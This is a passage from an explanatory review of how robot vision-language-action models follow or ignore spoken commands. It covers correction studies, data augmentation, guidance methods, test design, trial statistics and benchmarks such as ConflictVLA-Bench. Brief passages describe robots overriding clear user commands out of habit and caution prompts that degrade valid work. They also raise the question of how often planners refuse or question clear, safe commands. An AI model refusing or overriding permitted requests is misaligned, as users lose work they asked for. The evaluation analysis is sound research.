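The comparison with a new seed is slightly biased against the corrections, because the corrected trials reused the random seed that had already led to failure. The comparison between correct and inverted advice doesn't have this problem, and none of the five models did significantly better with correct advice. LangForce succeeded in 6.0% of trials with correct advice and 1.2% with inverted advice, but with only 84 failed trials to retry, that difference could be chance.

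Park and colleagues also had a second model watch the robot and give it a new instruction at every check. This lowered the success rate of all five VLAs, by an average of 12.9 percentage points for the general models and 17.0 for the other two. Some of those instructions may have been wrong, since a fairly small model wrote them during the task.

The researchers again attribute this to redundant words in the training data. Each recording has one instruction, such as "put the carrot on the plate", which stays the same while the robot approaches, grasps and lifts. The instruction can identify the task but not the next movement. To test this explanation, the researchers kept the recordings, added 272,662 short descriptions of individual stages and retrained the models. They then compared the robot's path after a correction with its path after the inverted correction. The paths differed in the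 right direction in about 84% of cases with the retrained models and about 53% with matching models trained without the new descriptions, where chance would give 50%.

Responding to direction words did not consistently make the robots more successful, and it did not extend to other kinds of advice. In one new test, a transparent barrier blocked one side of a carrot, and only the command indicated which side was open. In every successful trial, the arm passed over the barrier. When the command specified which end of the carrot to grasp, the retrained models obeyed in 35% of their successful trials, compared with the 50% expected if they had ignored the words. The added descriptions had hardly ever mentioned parts of objects or which side to approach from.

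For a household robot, this affects whether a user can correct a mistake in progress. A VLA that, unlike Röder and Eppe's arm, wasn't trained on corrections may ignore "no, further left" even as its gripper closes on the green mug.

### Adding the commands that the recordings lack

If words lose their effect because each scene goes with one command, a developer can add more commands for the same scene. Recording new demonstrations is slow, so Glossop, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CAST*, generate them from existing recordings:

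1. They divide each recording into simple movements and find the points where one ends and another begins.
2. At each of these points, they show the camera image to a vision-language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and ask for something else the robot could have done. If the robot put corn in a pot and there is also a plate, the new instruction might be "put the corn on the plate".
3. A model also supplies a simpler command that fits the new instruction, such as "move the corn to the plate".
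4. A second robot policy, trained on simple commands, generates the movements that would begin the new action.
5. The new instruction and movements join the training data, paired with the original image.

Simple commands are easier to follow because they give more information about the movement. "Turn left" corresponds to a left turn in any scene, so the second policy has much less opportunity to ignore the words.

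Glossop and colleagues justify the method with a lower limit on the information that commands carry. Write o for the image and ℓᵃ for the simple command:

I(a; ℓ | o) ≥ H(ℓᵃ | o) − H(ℓᵃ | ℓ, o)

The first term on the right is large when the data contain several different movements from the same view. The second is small when the full instruction determines which movement to make. If the robot fetches the blue mug in half the examples and the green one in the other half, and every instruction names the right mug, the limit is 1 − 0 = 1 bit.

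Wrong labels reduce this limit quickly. If 30% of the instructions named the wrong mug, it would be only 0.12 bits. This is a concern because human judges found only about 70% of the generated counterfactual labels correct, and about 60% of the generated descriptions of what the robot had really done. But most of these errors concerned how the movement fitted the surroundings, such as a path that would probably end in a collision, and may harm obedience less than naming the wrong object.

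In real-world tests, a wheeled robot trained with the extra data followed navigation instructions far better than one trained without it. The researchers report a gain of 27%, which must mean percentage points, because they also describe it as roughly a doubling. A robot arm trained with the extra data succeeded about twice as often as one trained without it at six pick-and-place tasks when other objects were in view. The two versions of the arm performed similarly when those objects were absent. These results are consistent with the training improving obedience rather than dexterity, though each version of the arm was tested in only 60 trials.

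The method generates instructions and movements but no new images, so the robot practises starting towards the blue mug from the view in the original recording and never sees the kitchen from halfway there.

### Amplifying the effect of the command

A developer can also adjust a finished model. Fang and colleagues' *Counterfactual Action Guidance* (CAG) calculates two movements at every step, one with the command and one without it, and exaggerates the difference:

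a = a_without + ω × (a_with − a_without)

When ω is 1, the result is the model's ordinary movement. Suppose the blue mug is 30 centimetres to the right of the green one. Without a command the arm heads for the green mug, and with the command "blue" it heads for a point 20 centimetres to the right of the green mug. Setting ω to 1.5 moves the target to 30 centimetres, where the blue mug is, and setting it to 3 moves the target to 60 centimetres, well past the blue mug. If the arm heads for the green mug with or without the command, the difference is zero and changing ω does not move the target.

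The movement without a command can come from the same model with its command removed, which requires no extra training, or from a separate model trained only on images. The table gives the results, in percent, for π0.5 on LIBERO-CF with ω set to 1.5.

| Method | Touched requested object | Completed requested task | Completed usual task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 30.8 | 13.2 | 60.9 |
| Guidance, same model | 40.5 | 16.8 | 43.5 |
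| Guidance, separate model | 46.3 | 21.7 | 36.2 |

Guidance reduced disobedience substantially, but even the better version completed the usual task more often than the requested one. OpenVLA-OFT, which had responded least to commands, completed only 2.1% of the requested tasks with guidance, up from 0.4% without it. On the real arm, the separate-model version raised π0.5's success rate by an average of 17.2 percentage points.

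A few recordings of unusual tasks may help more than guidance does. Fang and colleagues tested four unusual commands on a real robot arm, with 10 trials of each. With no recordings of those tasks, the robot succeeded in 3 of the 40 trials, and guidance raised this to 8. With two recordings of each task and no guidance, it succeeded in 22, and with both it succeeded in 30. Each usual task had 20 recordings, so even a small share of clear but unusual commands made a large difference. The trials are too few to show what share a household robot would need.

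With guidance, each calculation takes about 130 milliseconds instead of 80, and the separate model nearly doubles the memory required. Fang and colleagues report that their real robot did its usual tasks as well as before, but when Zhang and colleagues ran the training-free version on π0.5 in simulation, success on the original LIBERO tasks fell from 96.7% to 87.7%.

They also found that guidance can make an instruction shortcut worse. After they moved the alphabet soup, π0.5 reached it in 21 of 50 trials without guidance but in only 5 with guidance. Most of the time, the guided arm went to where the soup had been and closed its gripper on the butter that was now there. CAG amplifies every effect of the command, including its tendency to send the arm to a memorised location.

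Zhang and colleagues propose *Pathway-Separated Guidance*, which treats the two routes in π0.5 differently. At each step in generating a movement, the model predicts a direction of change v. The researchers measure how much v changes when they block the route through the image (v_g) and when they block the direct route (v_d). They then use:

v_new = v + 5v_g − v_d

This amplifies the effect of finding the named object in the image and removes the direct effect of the words. It raised success in LIBERO's Object suite from 16.6% to 40.8% when objects had swapped places, while success on the original tasks fell only from 96.7% to 95.2%. Success rose less, from 29.6% to 34.3%, when the request was for a different object or task in an unchanged scene.

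The paper compares CAG with its own method, whose settings were chosen using some of the starting positions that later appeared in the test. The method also depends on what the model can already locate. For the barbecue sauce, the model's attention from the object's name did not pick out the right bottle, and neither half of the correction helped.

### Separating habit from language during training

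Lian and colleagues apply a similar idea earlier, while the model is still learning. Ideally, they want to reward a movement for being more likely with the command than without it:

log [π(a | v, ℓ) / p(a | v)]

If a robot reaches for the blue mug with probability 0.9 when it hears "blue" and 0.1 when it hears nothing, the ratio is 9 and the reward, which is the logarithm of the ratio, is positive. If it reaches for the green mug with the same probability whether it hears "blue" or nothing, the ratio is 1 and the reward is zero.

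Their method, LangForce, estimates the two probabilities with one network. It adds 64 learned *query tokens*, extra pieces of input that collect the information needed for movement and pass it to the part of the network that controls the arm. The network can use only what comes earlier in its input, so the order determines what the queries contain:

1. In the first pass, the order is image, queries, command. The queries can draw only on the image, and the arm controller learns the vision-only prior from them.
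2. In the second pass, the order is image, command, queries. The queries can draw on both, and the controller learns to carry out the command.
3. An additional reward encourages the network to make the command easier to predict from the image and the first-pass queries together than from the image alone.

The total training loss weights the second pass at 0.7, the first pass at 0.3 and the additional reward at 0.1. After training, the robot uses only the second pass, so it runs as fast as before.

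The third step is harder to justify than the ideal formula. The first-pass queries have access only to the image, so they can't contain any information about the command that isn't in the image. The reward may help in some other way, such as by keeping the network's language abilities in use. Lian and colleagues found that LangForce could still solve a written mathematics problem after robot training, while the ordinary version produced gibberish.

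Success on four SimplerEnv tasks rose from 55.2% to 66.5% with LangForce, and adding the queries alone accounted for only 2.3 points of that gain. On the RoboCasa tasks, where commands had made little difference, LangForce reached 52.6%, against 47.8% for the ordinary model.

Those benchmarks are weak tests of obedience, because a robot can do many of the tasks without the words. A trial with a real arm is more relevant. The researchers recorded 100 demonstrations for each of four vegetables in the same scene, then asked the robot for one vegetable at a time. LangForce succeeded in 97 of 120 trials and the ordinary model in 71, but the published totals don't distinguish picking the wrong vegetable from dropping the right one. Park and colleagues included LangForce in their tests with corrections, and any improvement in choosing the right object did not clearly extend to following advice about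 how to move.

Lian and colleagues regard their method as a way to get more from existing recordings, and consider better data the more fundamental remedy. They recommend that developers deliberately collect ambiguous scenes, where the robot can tell what to do only from the command. For the kitchen robot, developers would record it fetching sometimes the blue mug and sometimes the green one from the same counter, with both mugs in view.

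## Testing whether a robot still obeys clear commands

A developer who trains a robot to catch slips of the tongue will naturally test it on such slips, but a robot that ignores language altogether can pass that test. If every test user says "blue" and means the green mug they usually drink from, the robot can get a perfect score by always fetching the usual mug.

### Three kinds of command

The table shows how two idealised robots would score on 300 commands, 100 of each kind. Both mugs are always on the counter, and the green one is the usual choice. The literal robot brings whichever mug the user names. The scene robot has a scene shortcut, so it always brings the green one.

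| Robot | Mislabelled (says "blue", wants green) | Clear and usual (says "green", wants green) | Clear and unusual (says "blue", wants blue) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal robot | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Scene robot | 100 | 100 | 0 |

On the mislabelled and usual commands combined, the scene robot makes no mistakes and the literal robot fails half the time. Only the clear but unusual commands show that the scene robot ignores what people say. The developer also has to report the three scores separately, because both robots get 200 of the 300 commands right in total.

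If the two kinds of "blue" command differ only in what the user intends, a robot can't tell them apart and so can't do well on both. It brings the green mug with the same probability x in either case, so its expected scores are 100x on the mislabelled commands and 100(1 − x) on the clear and unusual ones. These scores always add up to 100, so any training that raises one lowers the other by the same amount.

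To get a total above 100, the robot needs more evidence or an answer from the user. For example, if the users who want the blue mug are holding paintbrushes, the robot could learn to tell them from the users who misspoke. It could also ask "Did you mean the blue one?" whenever it hears "blue". If users always answer correctly, it scores 100 on each kind of command, but it asks people who spoke clearly 100 needless questions. Developers should therefore count questions separately from correct deliveries.

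### The procedure, step by step

The developer first decides which commands count as clear. In tests with people, the developer records which object each person wants, such as a particular mug, before they speak, then shows the scene and the command to a few observers. If the observers disagree about which object the words describe, the command is ambiguous and doesn't belong in this part of the test.

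In a simulator, software can do much of this work. *Beyond Linear Decodability* (2026) describes one such test, RoboTwin-IF. Many earlier command generators fill in a template's blanks one at a time, which can easily produce a request for "the smallest mug" in a scene with only one mug. RoboTwin-IF's program checks all the objects together and keeps only combinations that meet every condition. It then produces the instruction and the success check from the same description of the goal, which helps keep the two consistent.

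Next, the developer rules out clumsiness by putting the blue mug on the counter alone and asking for it.

The developer then puts the green mug back and keeps the mugs, the lighting and the arm's starting position the same while the user asks for green in one run and blue in the next. If the robot makes the same movements both times, the word "blue" had no effect. RoboTwin-IF uses this method, with goals that include picking out the leftmost, largest or nearest object. In a separate set of runs, the developer should swap the mugs to expose any instruction shortcut.

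Some of the commands must be unusual but harmless, such as a request for the less popular mug, so that the robot has no good reason to refuse or query them. A request to throw the mugs in the bin would be unsuitable, because a sensible robot might well check first.

The test also needs users with strong habits, weak habits and none. If a user's habit is strong enough, a robot that correctly weighs words against context behaves exactly like the scene robot. If the user has no habit, the robot that weighs both brings the blue mug, while the scene robot still brings the green one.

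The developer records the robot's movements as well as the outcome. When asked for the blue mug, one robot may reach for the green mug and knock it over, while another may reach for the blue mug and drop it. Both robots fail, but only the first went for the wrong mug. The developer can separate these cases by recording which object the gripper touches, as Fang and colleagues did in LIBERO-CF. A household test should also record pauses, questions and changes of direction.

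Developers often use another AI model to score recordings, and that model needs its own test. *RoboValue* (2026) examines *value models*, which estimate from a recording how much progress a robot has made towards the goal in an instruction. The test keeps the recording fixed and changes the object, action, placement or constraint in the instruction. A good value model should always give the highest score to the instruction that the robot carried out. Some models gave the true and altered instructions the same score. Others, including Anthropic's general-purpose Claude Opus 5.5, did this far less often but still scored some altered instructions higher than the true one. A developer can run the same check with mugs by showing the scorer a recording of a robot delivering the green mug and asking whether it fulfilled a request for the blue one.

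Finally, the developer repeats the whole test with the same scenes and starting positions after every change to the training, even changes that seem unrelated to language. For example, a thousand new recordings of a robot picking up the green mug might improve its grip but also strengthen its scene shortcut. The test commands must stay out of the training data, or the robot may learn those particular responses without becoming more obedient.

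### How many trials the test needs

Suppose the robot overrides a clear and unusual command with probability p, and the trials are independent. The probability of seeing no overrides in n trials is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a robot overrides clear commands at a rate p, the chance of seeing no overrides in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. For p = 1%, this chance falls just below 5% at n = 299, so after about 300 trials without an override, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. Experiments with real robot arms commonly use ten trials per command. By the same formula, a robot that makes no overrides in ten trials could still have a true rate of up to 26%. For small rates, the upper limit is approximately 3/n.

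A single override doesn't prove that the rate is above 1%, but the developer then needs more trials to show that it is below: 473 in total with one override, or 628 with two. The developer should choose the number of trials and the permitted number of overrides in advance, because someone who keeps testing until the result looks good can eventually pass a bad robot. A strict limit can also fail a good robot, since one with a true rate of 0.1% has a 26% chance of making at least one override in 300 trials.

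Whether 1% is good enough depends on how often people make unusual requests. At that rate, a household that makes ten a week would see an override about every ten weeks, which may be tolerable when the robot is handling mugs but not when it is handling medicine. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes 2,995 trials without an override.

These numbers hold only if each trial provides new information. If the developer runs the same command 300 times with the same two mugs on the same counter, the result applies only to that setup. A better test would use 300 different combinations of kitchens, objects and wordings, chosen to resemble what households will ask for.

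Detecting a change in the override rate after training takes more trials than checking that the rate is below a limit. If the rate has risen from 1% to 3%, the developer needs about 770 trials of each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A simulator can easily run that many. On a real robot, at two minutes per trial, testing both versions would take about 51 hours, so developers will probably do most of this testing in simulation and check a sample on the real robot.

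### Paired runs in ConflictVLA-Bench

The largest paired test of this kind looks at the opposite problem, which is whether robots stop when they can't carry out a command as given. Hou, Wu and Chang (2026), in *ConflictVLA-Bench*, started with the 40 standard LIBERO tasks and wrote faulty versions of their commands. The faults fall into four families:

- The command contradicts itself.
- It names an object that isn't in the scene.
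- It describes the position of an object wrongly.
- It asks for something physically impossible.

Each command involves one or more steps and contains one or more faults. The researchers inspected every case by hand and removed any that didn't work, such as those where a supposedly missing object was in view. This left 1,413 faulty commands, which the researchers used with two prompts each to make 2,826 conflict tasks.

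The eight VLAs tested had all been trained on LIBERO beforehand. Six belong to the OpenVLA, π and GR00T families. The other two, VLA-JEPA and UniVLA, also learn to predict how a scene will change. Each model attempted every conflict task from five starting positions, and the 40 valid tasks from the same positions with both prompts, for 14,530 runs per model.

Hou and colleagues matched every conflict run with a valid run of the same task, from the same position and with the same prompt. They checked whether the robot completed the original task in each. If it did so in the conflict run, the faulty command hadn't stopped it. If it didn't, it may have given up the task, or it may have carried on and fumbled. They call the second pattern *Failed Persistence*.

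To look for it, they selected the pairs in which the robot completed the valid run but not the conflict run. This excluded tasks the robot couldn't do anyway. They then compared the movements in three ways.

*Target approach* is how much closer the gripper got to the original object in the conflict run, as a percentage of how much closer it got in the valid run. If the gripper got 40 centimetres closer in the valid run and 30 centimetres closer in the conflict run, the score is 75%.

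*Trajectory similarity* compares the two paths of the gripper. An algorithm lines up the paths, allowing for differences in speed, and finds the average distance d between them. The score is:

exp(−d / 10 cm)

Identical paths score 100%, and paths 10 centimetres apart score 37%. The researchers calculated this score for the whole run and for the first 20 actions.

*Action suppression* measures how much smaller the arm's movements are than in the valid run. It is 100% if the robot refuses by staying still and zero if it moves as vigorously as usual.

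The table gives the results, in percent, for the standard prompt, which doesn't mention that a command might be faulty. The last three columns cover only the selected pairs, in which the valid run succeeded and the conflict run failed.

| Model | Original task done, valid command | Original task done, faulty command | Target approach | Similarity, first 20 actions | Action suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
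| OpenVLA | 78.7 | 22.5 | 68.7 | 76.1 | 37.0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 98.3 | 71.1 | 64.0 | 69.4 | 19.3 |
| π0 | 93.1 | 57.6 | 68.8 | 74.0 | 13.3 |
| π0-FAST | 83.4 | 44.8 | 74.1 | 84.5 | 17.8 |
| π0.5 | 94.5 | 77.2 | 58.6 | 65.3 | 19.2 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 92.1 | 63.2 | 67.7 | 75.0 | 19.9 |
| VLA-JEPA | 99.0 | 69.1 | 67.4 | 73.4 | 32.0 |
| UniVLA | 84.1 | 59.5 | 70.2 | 80.6 | 20.1 |

Faulty commands lowered every model's completion rate, but most models still completed the original task in more than half of runs. π0.5 completed it in 77.2% of conflict runs, compared with 94.5% of valid ones. When the command contradicted itself, π0.5 still completed 93.8% of the original tasks, compared with 95.0% without the fault.

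OpenVLA often set off to carry out the original task even when it didn't complete it. In its failed runs, the gripper still covered about two thirds of the usual approach to the original object. Anyone who counted only completed tasks would see a fall of 56.2 percentage points, which makes OpenVLA look the most responsive, and might wrongly credit it with refusing commands.

Completion rates also varied with the kind of fault in the command. Averaged over the eight models, robots completed the original task in 69.9% of runs when the command contradicted itself, 64.3% when an object was missing, about 51% when the command gave a wrong position and 47% when it asked for something impossible. Action suppression stayed between 10.6% and 12.7% for all four kinds of fault, so the lower completion rates didn't come from robots that stopped moving.

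### What the movement measures can and cannot establish

A similarity score of 65% over the first 20 actions corresponds to an average gap of about 4 centimetres. But both runs start from the same position, and an arm can't move very far in 20 small steps, so two runs towards different objects might look almost as similar. Hou and colleagues don't provide that comparison, which makes the early similarity scores weaker evidence of persistence than they seem.

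Target approach is better evidence because it covers the whole run. In at least a quarter of each model's failed runs, the gripper completed about 90% or more of its usual approach to the target. But the failures varied widely, and the researchers do not describe all of them as persistence. They also make no claim about whether a model recognised the fault.

Completing the original task isn't always a mistake either. If a user asks for "the bowl to the left of the plate" and the only bowl is on the right, a helpful robot might reasonably fetch that bowl. ConflictVLA-Bench can't distinguish this repair from a scene shortcut, for the same reason that a test of mislabelled commands can't. Nobody trained these eight models to repair commands, so a scene shortcut is more likely. To distinguish the two in a robot with such training, the developer would need to add clear commands for other objects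 in the same scenes.

The same design works for those commands if the developer replaces the faulty command with a second clear one. The developer pairs "Bring me the green mug" with "Bring me the blue mug" and measures the robot's approach to the green mug in both runs. A high score in the second run means that the robot started to override the user, even if it then changed course and delivered the blue mug. The mugs need to stand well apart, because otherwise a gripper on its way to the blue one also gets close to the green one.

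The number of runs in such a benchmark can also make its results look more precise than they are. With the standard prompt, each model made 7,065 conflict runs, but the researchers matched them with only 200 valid runs, from 40 tasks. The conflict runs therefore don't count as 7,065 independent trials in a sample-size calculation.

### A prompt that disrupted valid tasks

The second prompt told the robot to check whether the command made sense and to hold back if it found a conflict. Unlike RoboAbstention's tests of similar prompts, Hou and colleagues' test included valid tasks, so they could measure how much the prompt worsened the robot's performance on them.

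The new prompt severely reduced two models' success on valid tasks, and by more than it reduced their response to faulty commands. π0-FAST completed the original task in 20.8 percentage points fewer of the conflict runs, but its success on valid tasks fell by 38.8 points. OpenVLA's rate fell by 5.4 points on conflict tasks and 20.2 points on valid ones.

The other six models changed less, and in no consistent direction. Four of the eight models approached the original object less with the new prompt, and four moved less vigorously. No model improved on both of these measures and both versions of trajectory similarity. The researchers present these differences as descriptive and did not test them for statistical significance.

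One explanation is that the models never learned to act on such a warning. They trained on short commands such as "put the bowl on the plate", so a paragraph of extra text may confuse them. A developer could check this by adding an irrelevant passage of the same length instead. If success on valid tasks falls just as far, the drop is mostly due to the prompt's length. Similar warnings worked much better on the planners in RoboAbstention, but a planner can decline a command, while a VLA that produces only movements can at best keep still.

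### What robot developers publish

Developers test whether their robots follow language, and some of their tests are good. But none of the published tests described below combines clear and unusual commands with mislabelled ones, so nobody can use them to fill in all three columns for a commercial robot model.

Nvidia used one of the simplest test designs for GR00T N1.5, a model for humanoid robots that it unveiled at the Computex trade show in 2025, according to The Decoder. Two fruits lie on a table, and the command names the one the robot should put on a plate. The named fruit is equally likely to start near the robot's left hand or its right, so the robot can't succeed by always using the same hand.

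The earlier model, GR00T N1, followed the command 46.6% of the time, about what it would have scored by choosing at random. GR00T N1.5 followed it 93.3% of the time. The share of trials in which the robot also finished the task rose from 43.3% to 83.0%.

When GR00T N1 went for the right fruit, it finished the task about 93% of the time, compared with 89% for its successor (the success rate divided by the rate of going for the right fruit). The newer model was no better at handling fruit, and its whole gain came from choosing the fruit named in the command more often. A developer who looked only at GR00T N1's 43.3% success rate might have tried to improve the robot's grip.

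The two-fruit test resembles a request from a user with no habit, so it doesn't show what the robot would do if it had put the apple on the plate a thousand times and somebody asked for the pear. Nvidia says on its page for the next version, GR00T N1.6, that following language across many tasks is still a challenge for current VLAs, and that more detailed labels for the stages of a task help but don't make the ability robust.

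Physical Intelligence comes closest to testing clear and unusual commands. In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) describe three kinds of test for the company's April 2026 model of the same name. In the first, robots followed sequences of three to six instructions in four kitchens and two bedrooms where they had never trained. The second used indirect descriptions, such as "pick up the fruit on the largest plate". The researchers report that π0.7 did better than π0.5 and π0.6 in both.

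The third was designed to go against what the robot had learned in training. The robot had learned to clear tables by putting rubbish in a bin and dishes in a tub. For "Reverse Bussing", the researchers told it to do the opposite with 12 objects. For "Reverse Fridge to Microwave", they told it to move food from the microwave to the fridge, although they had only collected recordings of food being moved from the fridge to the microwave. π0.7 did far better than the earlier models on both tasks.

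On the fridge task, the robot's model needed a second model that generates pictures of what the scene should look like a few seconds later. Ai and colleagues consider these pictures critical to its success on the task. The second model had learned from many images and videos from outside robotics, so it could illustrate an instruction that contradicted the robot's own recordings.

The scores don't fully show what the robots did when they failed. In Reverse Bussing, each object in the right container earns a point. A robot that obeys for six objects and follows its old habit for the other six scores the same as one that leaves the other six on the table. On the fridge task, four of the six points are for opening and closing the two doors, so a robot that tried to follow its old routine could earn all four without moving the food. Counting how often each robot carried out the usual task, as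 LIBERO-CF does, would distinguish habit from incomplete work.

Reverse Bussing also rewards a kind of obedience that households may not want. Someone who asks a robot to throw the plates away may well have misspoken, but a robot would earn no points for asking "Are you sure?" The task is a good measure of whether a VLA responds to words, but using it to train a complete household robot could discourage useful questions.

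Ai and colleagues report that they can't always tell whether the robot has seen something similar to a test, because their training data contain so many scenes and tasks. A request that looks unusual to the developer may therefore resemble ones the robot was trained on. To be sure that a command goes against the robot's habits, the developer can leave it out of the training data, or count how often each object was the target in similar scenes.

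Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* page reports that the model's average progress score was 0.83 out of 1 on familiar tasks and 0.76 on instruction generalisation, which tests new instructions. Its lowest score was 0.54, on tests that required new actions. The drop of 0.07 between familiar tasks and new instructions suggests that new instructions weren't a major obstacle. But a progress score measures how far the robot got through a task, so it doesn't show whether the robot lost marks by reaching for the wrong object or by dropping the right one.

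*Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), the model card for Google DeepMind's smaller model that runs on the robot itself, gives less detailed results. It reports that the developers assessed instruction following on unfamiliar tasks, but its published figures are success rates after different amounts of training. On one type of robot arm, success rose from 6.7% to 53.3% with more training data. Those figures measure how quickly the model adapts to a new robot. A robot that inferred its task from the scene and ignored the command could produce the same results if each test scene had only one task.

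The safety tests for the same generation of models check whether a robot holds back when it should. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduces ASIMOV-Agentic, a benchmark that measures whether the planner refuses unsafe actions, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks a person for help when uncertain. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports gains on Safety Instruction Following, which tests whether the planner respects physical constraints. These abilities help a robot deal with faulty commands, but to interpret the scores, a developer also needs to know how often the planner refuses or questions clear, safe commands.

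Google DeepMind introduced its next model on 10 November 2026. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presents it as an advance in dexterity, reliability and safety. *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (Infobae, 2026) reports that the company tested it on more than 200 tasks and that its success rates were 30% to 100% higher than the previous version's, depending on the type of task. In two Mercedes-Benz factories, humanoid robots running the model sorted car parts into trays with a 96% success rate.

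The factory robots had to place parts in the order each car required, so they couldn't succeed by repeating one fixed movement. But their instructions came from a production workflow, which is unlikely to contain slips of the tongue or changes of mind. A developer would have to test separately how the same model treats a request for the blue mug when a green one is also there and everyone has asked for the green one for months.
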